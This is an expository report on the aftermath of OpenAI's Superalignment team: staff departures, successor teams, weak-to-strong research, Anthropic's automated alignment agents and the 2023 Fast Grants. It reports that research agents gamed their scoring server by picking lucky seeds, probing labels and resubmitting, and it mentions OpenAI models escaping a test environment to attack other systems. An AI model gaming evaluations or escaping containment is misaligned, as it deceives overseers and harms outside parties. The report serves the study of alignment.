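OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn understood this as a shift from theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was building.

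Integrating alignment researchers with the people training a model can help them see its faults early and get fixes into the product. It can also keep them from drifting into problems that nobody else in the company cares about. But when researchers on long-term problems report to managers who have a model to release, those problems are the easiest to postpone. The Superalignment team existed because OpenAI believed that its current methods would stop working on much more capable systems, and testing today's models reveals little about that.

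Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI to work, because it had the most capable models, great resources and talented colleagues. He argued that people like Sutskever and Leike would leave only if they were sure the company had abandoned its commitment. He rejected the idea that OpenAI had simply closed a department it no longer needed, because both men could easily have moved to prestigious jobs making its models more capable. He thought that even honest disagreement inside the company would not excuse closing the team ten months after calling its subject an existential threat.

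Salib's argument overstates what Leike gave up. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, and Anthropic also had leading models and a large alignment staff. Moving there would have made sense if he only thought Anthropic would give him more chips. Sutskever's exit is even harder to interpret. He had tried to remove the chief executive and failed, so he would probably have left even if his team had received all the chips it wanted. In his farewell he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

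Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered concern about runaway AI exaggerated. On their view, the company lost little by giving up research on a hypothetical superintelligence. Their doubts about the value of that research would not excuse OpenAI for breaking its promise, if it did.

### Where the members went

Leike continued much the same research at Anthropic, with a new team and new compute. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only declared product is a safe superintelligence. It has published very little research, so outsiders can't tell how much of its work resembles what his team did at OpenAI.

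John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked outside the Superalignment team, left in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that his exit left OpenAI with three of its 11 founders. He too went to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment but was not leaving for lack of support for that research at OpenAI. His statement counts against the idea that researchers left because OpenAI neglected alignment, although a departing co-founder has reasons to be polite. After about six months at Anthropic, he joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

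Aschenbrenner left alignment research, published a long series of essays on the race to build AGI, and started an investment fund focused on AI. Izmailov stayed in machine learning research and appears to have later taken a post at New York University.

Four other researchers, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Steven Bills, had left by August 2024. Goldman lists their departures but not their next employers. At least some appear to have followed Leike to Anthropic.

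The largest group stayed at OpenAI through May. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people on the team, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

| Destination | Who | Did they continue alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI company | Leike; Schulman, for about six months; apparently some of Burns, Wu, Kirchner and Bills | yes, at Anthropic |
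| A new AI company | Sutskever | that is the company's declared aim, but it has published little |
| Finance | Aschenbrenner | no |
| A university | Izmailov, apparently | uncertain |
| Other teams at OpenAI | the rest of the roughly 25 | some did, on similar projects |

Leike's move is a clear example of migration. None of the people named here seems to have been stranded as Kettnaker was, mostly because AI companies were competing for people who knew how to train large models and could hire them within weeks.

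Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements included a strict promise not to criticise the company, and that departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. The provision gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet while it was in force, which may partly explain why the public record of the team relies so heavily on anonymous sources.

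### How many safety staff left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, a drop of nearly half.

Kokotajlo had no official figures. He had worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and still had friends there who worked on AGI safety, so the number is an informed estimate, made four months after he left. The names support it fairly well. Goldman lists ten people, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and William Saunders, another former colleague, gives fifteen.

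The starting figure of 30 is less certain. Kahn's sources put the Superalignment team alone at about 25 people after its leaders left, and Kokotajlo was describing AGI safety work across the company, including some governance staff. He may have counted safety researchers more strictly. If the true total was 45, for example, 14 departures would be 31%. It is also unclear how many researchers left other parts of OpenAI during the same months, and therefore how much of the loss was ordinary turnover in an industry where companies constantly hire from one another.

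Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" and denied that they had coordinated. He suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what those staff could publish.

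An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

### The teams that followed

The same month it dissolved the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across the company. The committee could oversee research, but it did not replace the team's experimental work.

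OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had a narrower scope and advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other teams. He said then that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gives the date as 25 September 2024. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that the company confirmed the reassignments. Achiam became "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving after almost nine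 years. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he thought it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a leading laboratory.

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, although Gizmodo called it the team's apparent successor. It had less than a third as many people, and its job was to promote OpenAI's mission, while Superalignment's was to find out how to supervise a model smarter than its supervisors. The end of Mission Alignment is therefore weak evidence about technical alignment research at OpenAI, which other teams were still doing.

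In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen attributed the change to OpenAI training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo thought this could be true of an immature industry and found no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to release products sooner.

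Wired found that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). This came just after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told Ana Maria Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement, but differ over whether specialists who share a manager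 are still a team and whether anyone below that manager sees all the risks together.

The figure of 20% came up again that month with a different meaning. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the extra computing OpenAI needed to watch its own models for dangerous behaviour. If the models use 100 units, monitoring takes about 20 more. That amount can rise or fall with use of the current models. It does not include experiments on how to align later ones, so OpenAI could do all of this monitoring without delivering anything it had promised in 2023.

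Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an evaluations group that began inside the Alignment Research Center, while METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account and a similar one from Balesni, who denied leaking anything.

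OpenAI's research leaders answered that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company would not discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In 2024, OpenAI and Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it had dismissed, also disagreed about whether he had shared anything sensitive outside the company.

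The same statement also gives some idea of OpenAI's alignment work in late 2026. The leaders pointed to published research on monitorability (how well people can follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving), openly released tests for it, and an alignment blog. So OpenAI was still doing alignment research, within a larger organisation under Glaese, but it no longer had a separate team with a deadline and a publicly promised share of the company's chips.

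OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will help assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. OpenAI doesn't employ the assessors, so it can't reassign them as it did the Superalignment team, but they still need its permission to work with its models.

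## Weak-to-strong generalisation after its team was dissolved

When OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment team in May 2024, the team's best-known line of research was five months old. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, dated 14 December 2023, presented it as a new approach to the team's central problem of how people can supervise models that are better than they are at a task.

### The problem and a stand-in for it

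Reinforcement learning from human feedback works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its raters can't tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run. Their ratings will contain mistakes, so training will reward some bad code, and the model might learn to copy the raters' judgement, errors included. But it may already be able to recognise good code, in which case even faulty ratings might be enough to teach it what the raters wanted.

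Researchers can't run this test on superhuman models that don't exist yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore put a small language model in the human's place. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model is the *weak supervisor*, and its labels contain errors.
2. They trained a much larger model, the *strong student*, on those labels.
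3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, a measure of what the larger model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 84% and the student gets 72%. The student has closed 12 of the 24 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the value is 0.5. The value would be 0 for a student that copied every label, mistakes included, and so also scored 60%, and 1 for a student that matched the ceiling.

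The measure can mislead when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 64%, a student that gained two points to reach 62% would also score 0.5, and one point of noise would change that score by 0.25.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
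|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into questions with two possible answers | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | a confidence term in the training objective |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at best when the two models were close in size | intermediate models |
| ChatGPT reward modelling (predict which answer people preferred) | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | extra training without labels |

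The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training.

The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped in chess, where plain training failed when the gap between models was large, but in early tests it helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

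Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

On the language benchmarks, students often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data, as they began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although all were trained to imitate it.

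Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their test might be too easy. First, a superhuman model will have learned a great deal about how people judge things, so it could predict the rater's verdict. Their student models had probably learned much less about the mistakes small language models make, so those mistakes were harder to imitate. Second, the students had trained on text by people who could already do the tasks. No such text exists for superhuman tasks, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. No method worked in every setting, and the team described its methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. The models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

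### Who took the method up

The method is easy to copy because it needs no human raters, it works with any two models of unequal ability, and the team released code for it. Burns and colleagues' paper passed peer review and appeared in the proceedings of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, the year OpenAI dissolved the team.

Researchers elsewhere began using the weak-to-strong method before the team was dissolved. Jianyuan Guo and colleagues applied it to image models in February 2024. EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open research on language models, ran experiments with the same three-model design and reported that the student often performed better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling model.

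Theorists tried to explain why the student should improve on its supervisor. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) appeared in the month OpenAI closed the team, as did a paper in which Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur tried to calculate the size of the gain. In the simplest case they analysed, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. That fits what Burns and colleagues had seen in their largest students, which disagreed most with the supervisor's mistakes.

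The theoretical work has continued. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) analyses how weak labels bring out features that the stronger model has already learned, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) studies what the stronger model's earlier training contributes. The second cites at least sixteen follow-ups to the 2023 paper, on subjects such as reasoning, trustworthiness, debate between models, and training data with misleading patterns.

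An annual survey gives a rough idea of how many people worked on the method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, published late that year, is based only on public information and about an hour's work on each research agenda. Arb Research produced the next edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, and spent about two hours on each agenda, keeping about 700 of more than 2,000 links. The 2025 figures below come from that edition's *Weak-to-strong generalization* entry.

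| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated full-time researchers | 10 to 50 | 2 to 20 |
| Papers and posts listed | 5 | 4 |
| Authors of the 2023 paper among the people named | Leike and Burns | none |

These figures are only weak evidence of a decline. The two staff estimates overlap, so the true number could have been 15 in both years. The surveys also miss a lot of work. Only one of the sixteen follow-ups mentioned above, the one on debate, appears in either edition's entry. The 2024 compilers warned that academic work was especially hard to find.

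The four papers listed for 2025 have 21 authors, none of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper. They include members of Max Tegmark's group at MIT. The sixteen follow-ups include one from Himabindu Lakkaraju's group at Harvard. No single funder supports this work. For 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the funders as the AI laboratories and EleutherAI's own funders.

But weak-to-strong generalisation did not grow with the field. It accounted for four of about 700 outputs (0.6%), compared with 44 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Arb Research found no named replacement for OpenAI's Superalignment team and no public alignment agenda at the company, though OpenAI may have continued some of the work privately.

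### Objections to the setup

The objections that Burns and colleagues raised to their own setup are still among the most important. They replied that earlier research was further from the real problem, because it used either theory and toy examples or people supervising models weaker than themselves. They saw the setup as something to refine, and later researchers have partly done so by choosing test questions that a model can't answer from memory. This removes one cause of inflated results, but the strong model has still learned from text by people who could do the task.

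In one of the four 2025 papers, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Part of the student's gain comes from knowing things the supervisor doesn't. A student with the same blind spots as its supervisor can't correct them, so the method may work less well for future pairs of models than it did when GPT-2-level models supervised GPT-4.

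A common answer to objections of this kind is that companies would combine weak-to-strong training with human feedback, debate and tools for inspecting a model's internals, so that one method catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines when this works. Three methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but 10% of the time if they failed for the same reason. One possible shared cause is that checking an answer may be no easier than producing it, which would undermine several of these methods at once.

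### Anthropic hands the problem to agents

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, resumed work on the problem at Anthropic. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported the results of giving the problem to AI agents. The work combined two of the Superalignment team's aims, since the team had also planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

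The weak supervisor and strong student were openly released Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed methods, trained models, sent predictions to a scoring server and shared findings on a common forum. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, and the work cost about $18,000. In the earlier example, where the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 84%, the student would score 65.5% with the researchers' best result and 83.3% with the agents'.

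The 0.97 may be too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were able to use the test set partly for practice. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a set of maths problems, agents found that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. On a set of programming problems, they ran the code. None of the authors had predicted these tricks.

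Wen and colleagues used only the chat task for the search and kept the maths and programming tasks for checking. They then tried two of the agents' methods on those tasks. The best one worked on both, and the other worked on maths but failed on programming.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the two researchers tuned others' published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The result is still impressive, but it is better evidence that agents can search quickly for a higher score than that they have solved the supervision problem.

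### The August 2026 paper

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different kind of task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Of the three, only Kirchner was an author of the 2023 paper. Chen Yueh-Han did the work in Anthropic's programme for outside fellows, and Jiaxin Wen is at Berkeley. The acknowledgements list ten people thanked for comments and no outside funder. Anthropic published the work on its blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

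The researchers chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, inventing facts, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks.

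The score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

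Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of the faults, but could not test and revise it. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method did better, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and some of that advantage is luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

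The researchers found less cheating than in April, either because it was rarer or because it was harder to detect. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most of which were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They excluded all 39, only one of which had reached the top three for its fault. They also warned that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could cheat in worse ways.

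In an experiment close to the weak-to-strong idea, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on their behavioural tests to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), and the tests covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well a model can supervise a far more capable one.

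### What the agents can't yet do

The April and August experiments both depend on a reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research has none. For example, an agent might have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to help build the next one. People would have to assess the agent's argument, and if neither they nor other agents noticed an error in it, they would use the model with false confidence in its safety. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone.

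Chen and colleagues accept the point, citing the paper and thanking Bowkis for comments. They chose known faults partly because they could judge fixes by benchmarks rather than human opinion. Their method doesn't cover, for example, the broader problem behind weak-to-strong generalisation, which is supervising work that people can't easily check. The agents also have nothing to improve if nobody has written a benchmark for a fault.

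Former members of the team are still building the automated researcher, now with Anthropic's money. OpenAI planned to build a system about as good as a human alignment researcher. Anthropic's agents match or beat people on tasks with a clear score, which is a narrower achievement.

### Models that criticise, and models that explain

The Superalignment team also wanted AI systems to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. One way is to train a model to point out mistakes in another model's answer, so that the rater only has to check the criticism. OpenAI published two papers on this goal in the summer after the dissolution. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes models that find faults in code. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Output* describes training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Leike had already left but was an author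 of both, so they mostly report work the team had finished or nearly finished.

At OpenAI this work continued and became part of ordinary engineering. Maja Trębacz, another author of the paper on bugs, said at a meeting reported in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* that a code-review model was checking every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. Of the three outcomes, this is closest to persistence, since OpenAI kept funding the work through other teams. The method survived partly because it is useful to a software company. Catching bugs in today's code is far from catching deliberate deception by a superhuman model, and companies won't necessarily fund research on deception for commercial reasons.

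Work on the broader problem of helping people give good feedback always extended beyond one team. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) placed 39% of the leading companies' relevant public papers in this category, a figure corrected for a coding error that had left out some papers. The count dates from September 2024, so it mostly reflects research done before the team closed.

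Automated interpretability means using one model to describe what the parts of another respond to. Steven Bills and other OpenAI researchers published a method for individual neurons in May 2023, two months before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. Transluce, a non-profit, has since built open tools for the same purpose. In 2024 it had about six staff, and its funders included Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and two OpenAI co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Arb Research listed five outputs in 2025 in its category for models that explain other models. The method therefore moved to new funders, but Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, had not been on the Superalignment team. Leo Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, was still at OpenAI in 2025, and Arb Research named him among the people trying to reverse-engineer models.

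### What moved with people and what spread through publication

Work on weak-to-strong generalisation also continued elsewhere. Leike and Kirchner took the problem to Anthropic, and their April 2026 paper, published almost two years after the dissolution, uses the same measure of success and includes the 2023 method as a baseline. In the meantime, university researchers and others published follow-ups without hiring anyone from the team. They needed only the 2023 paper, its code and two models, and Guo's group had started three months before OpenAI closed the team. This part of the work would probably have spread much as it did if the team had survived.

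The automated researcher depended more on particular people and on their new employer's resources. Kirchner co-wrote both Anthropic papers, and Leike co-wrote one. Both projects also needed agents that could run experiments for days. These did not exist in 2024, but Anthropic had them by 2026. Other companies might well have tried the same thing once their own agents were good enough, so the two researchers may have affected where and when the work happened more than whether it did. Anthropic has released the code for both projects, so this method can now spread by publication too.

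The large-scale experiments have been harder to continue elsewhere. OpenAI could test supervisors and students whose training compute differed by a factor of millions, and could use the private data behind ChatGPT's reward models. A university can't reproduce either. Wen and colleagues' student had only eight times as many parameters as its supervisor. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected they had drawn out the model's knowledge badly, since they had tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers.

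## The outside researchers OpenAI paid

The Superalignment team also funded researchers outside OpenAI. On 14 December 2023, the day it presented the team's weak-to-strong results, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million in grants to university groups, non-profits and students. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and three months later the team no longer existed, although some of its grants were meant to run for two years.

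### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI's launch post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers $100,000 to $2 million each. The company listed weak-to-strong generalisation first among the subjects it wanted to fund, followed by interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways of using AI to help people check AI. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline, that is, by 17 March. A University of Technology Sydney staff notice, *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives the grant term as one to two years.

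Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. OpenAI told applicants it hoped to pay the compute money directly to students, so that they, not their universities, would decide how to use it. Grant winners only had to send a short progress email every quarter and publish their results at the end. OpenAI also planned to put them in a chat group with its own researchers and to arrange office hours.

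OpenAI moved more than $2 million from planned prizes into the grants, according to a note on the transcript of a talk Burns gave that December. This suited applicants who could not afford to work unpaid.

It is unclear how much Schmidt contributed. A commenter under Yadav's forum post about the programme wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. If that is right, OpenAI put in at most $5 million.

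### Who got the money

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients. Universities' announcements, a CV and the acknowledgements in papers identify four awards.

The best-documented grant went to Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, then at Princeton. They acknowledged it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, June 2024), and Panda's CV (2026) lists it at $200,000. The University of Virginia announced a $200,000 grant to a professor named Meng, who planned to compare human-written training data with AI-generated data. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (July 2024), an author identified only by the initials RS thanked OpenAI for a "Superalignment grant".

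The fourth grant went to Oxford, which announced it on 13 November 2024, six months after OpenAI closed the team. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant would pay for Constantin Venhoff's doctorate in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a language model produce its answers.

The two known amounts come to $400,000, or 4% of the $10 million. The total number of awards is unknown. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the limits on award size would allow between five awards of $2 million and 100 of $100,000. At $200,000 each, there would have been 50 awards, and the four that can be traced would be 8% of the total. Oxford put the acceptance rate below 2%, so 50 awards would imply more than 2,500 applications.

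None of these sources records when the money arrived, but Oxford's announcement suggests that OpenAI was still honouring its awards well after it reassigned the team. One would expect this, because OpenAI, unlike FTX, had only closed a department and could still pay its bills.

### What recipients did with it

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's replies, which makes it easy to undo, and they proposed ways to make it last. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The Fast Grant probably contributed only a little, because the paper appeared less than three months after OpenAI was due to choose the winners, and much of the work must already have been under way. The researchers also acknowledged a Princeton fellowship, a research programme at Georgetown University and chips from two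 computing clusters, one of which belongs to the Center for AI Safety.

None of the four awards clearly paid for research on weak-to-strong generalisation. Meng's project came closest, because the Virginia group also wanted to know whether AI models might one day guide other models as well as people do. Four awards out of perhaps 50 are too few to show what the programme favoured overall.

Panda is the only recipient whose later funding is easy to follow. The CV lists these awards:

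| Year | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, Fast Grant | shallow alignment | $200,000 |
| 2024 | FAR AI | dataset optimisation | $150,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | encoded reasoning | $310,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | dataset optimisation | $310,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | efficient reasoning | $218,000 |

Panda kept working on safety with other backers' money. Later papers listed on Panda's website cover adjusting how a model refuses requests and letting users set its safety rules. This looks like a clear case of migration, but there were few backers. Open Philanthropy pays for FAR AI's grants, so it supplied, directly or indirectly, $988,000 of the $1,188,000 in the table, or 83%.

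The CV also lists a reinforcement learning job at Together AI from 2025, which may or may not include alignment work. Panda had an award-winning paper and therefore a better chance of finding new funding than most recipients, so Panda's record doesn't show how the others fared.

Venhoff's position was probably less secure. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three years or more, and the grants lasted two at most, so he would have needed other funding to finish unless OpenAI agreed to a longer term. Meng, as a professor, would have kept a salary when the grant ended but might have lost the students it paid for.

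### No second round

OpenAI described the student fellowship as lasting one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue the programme if it went well. It does not appear to have held a second round.

OpenAI plausibly stopped after one round because the team was dissolved. Four of the 18 people credited in the launch post left OpenAI within three months of the deadline: Aschenbrenner, who was listed first, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever. The remaining staff could still pay invoices, but OpenAI had lost several of the people most likely to hold the office hours, read the quarterly emails and argue for another $10 million. OpenAI may also have stopped after one round anyway, since it had only expressed a hope of continuing.

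Other organisations did run similar programmes year after year. Anthropic's fellows programme had reached its second cohort, of 32 people, by October 2025, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). The Future of Life Institute lists winners of its Buterin Fellowship for doctoral students in every year from 2023 to 2026. Unusually, that fellowship requires fellows who join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing to give half their pay to charity. OpenAI was unlikely to set such a rule for its own fellowship, since it was a likely employer of the fellows.

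In April 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes it as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring. It is less than half as long as the 2024 student fellowship. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI publicised the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had closed its safety teams, though the programme must have taken longer than that to plan.

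### Who else paid for the same directions

FAR AI, the non-profit that handled the Inverse Scaling prizes, runs its own grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Its *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients, who are Panda, Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. Panda's project is to make alignment harder to remove, which is close to the subject of the Fast Grant, although the CV lists it under dataset optimisation.

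Tomlin's project uses weak-to-strong generalisation to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go. The original experiments had no superhuman model to test, but in these games the strong model plays better than any person. The drawback is that many of the tasks that worry alignment researchers lack the clear measure of success that a game's rules provide.

FAR AI did not have enough staff to assess open applications, so it considered only people nominated by experts with a strong record. The Fast Grants were aimed at newcomers, who are unlikely to know anyone who could nominate them. If all four listed grants were the size of Panda's, they would total $600,000, or 5% of the $12 million, so either the list is incomplete or FAR AI still had most of its money to spend.

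The Alignment Project is much larger. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them all, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with under 2% for the Fast Grants, though OpenAI's short form may have attracted more long-shot applications.

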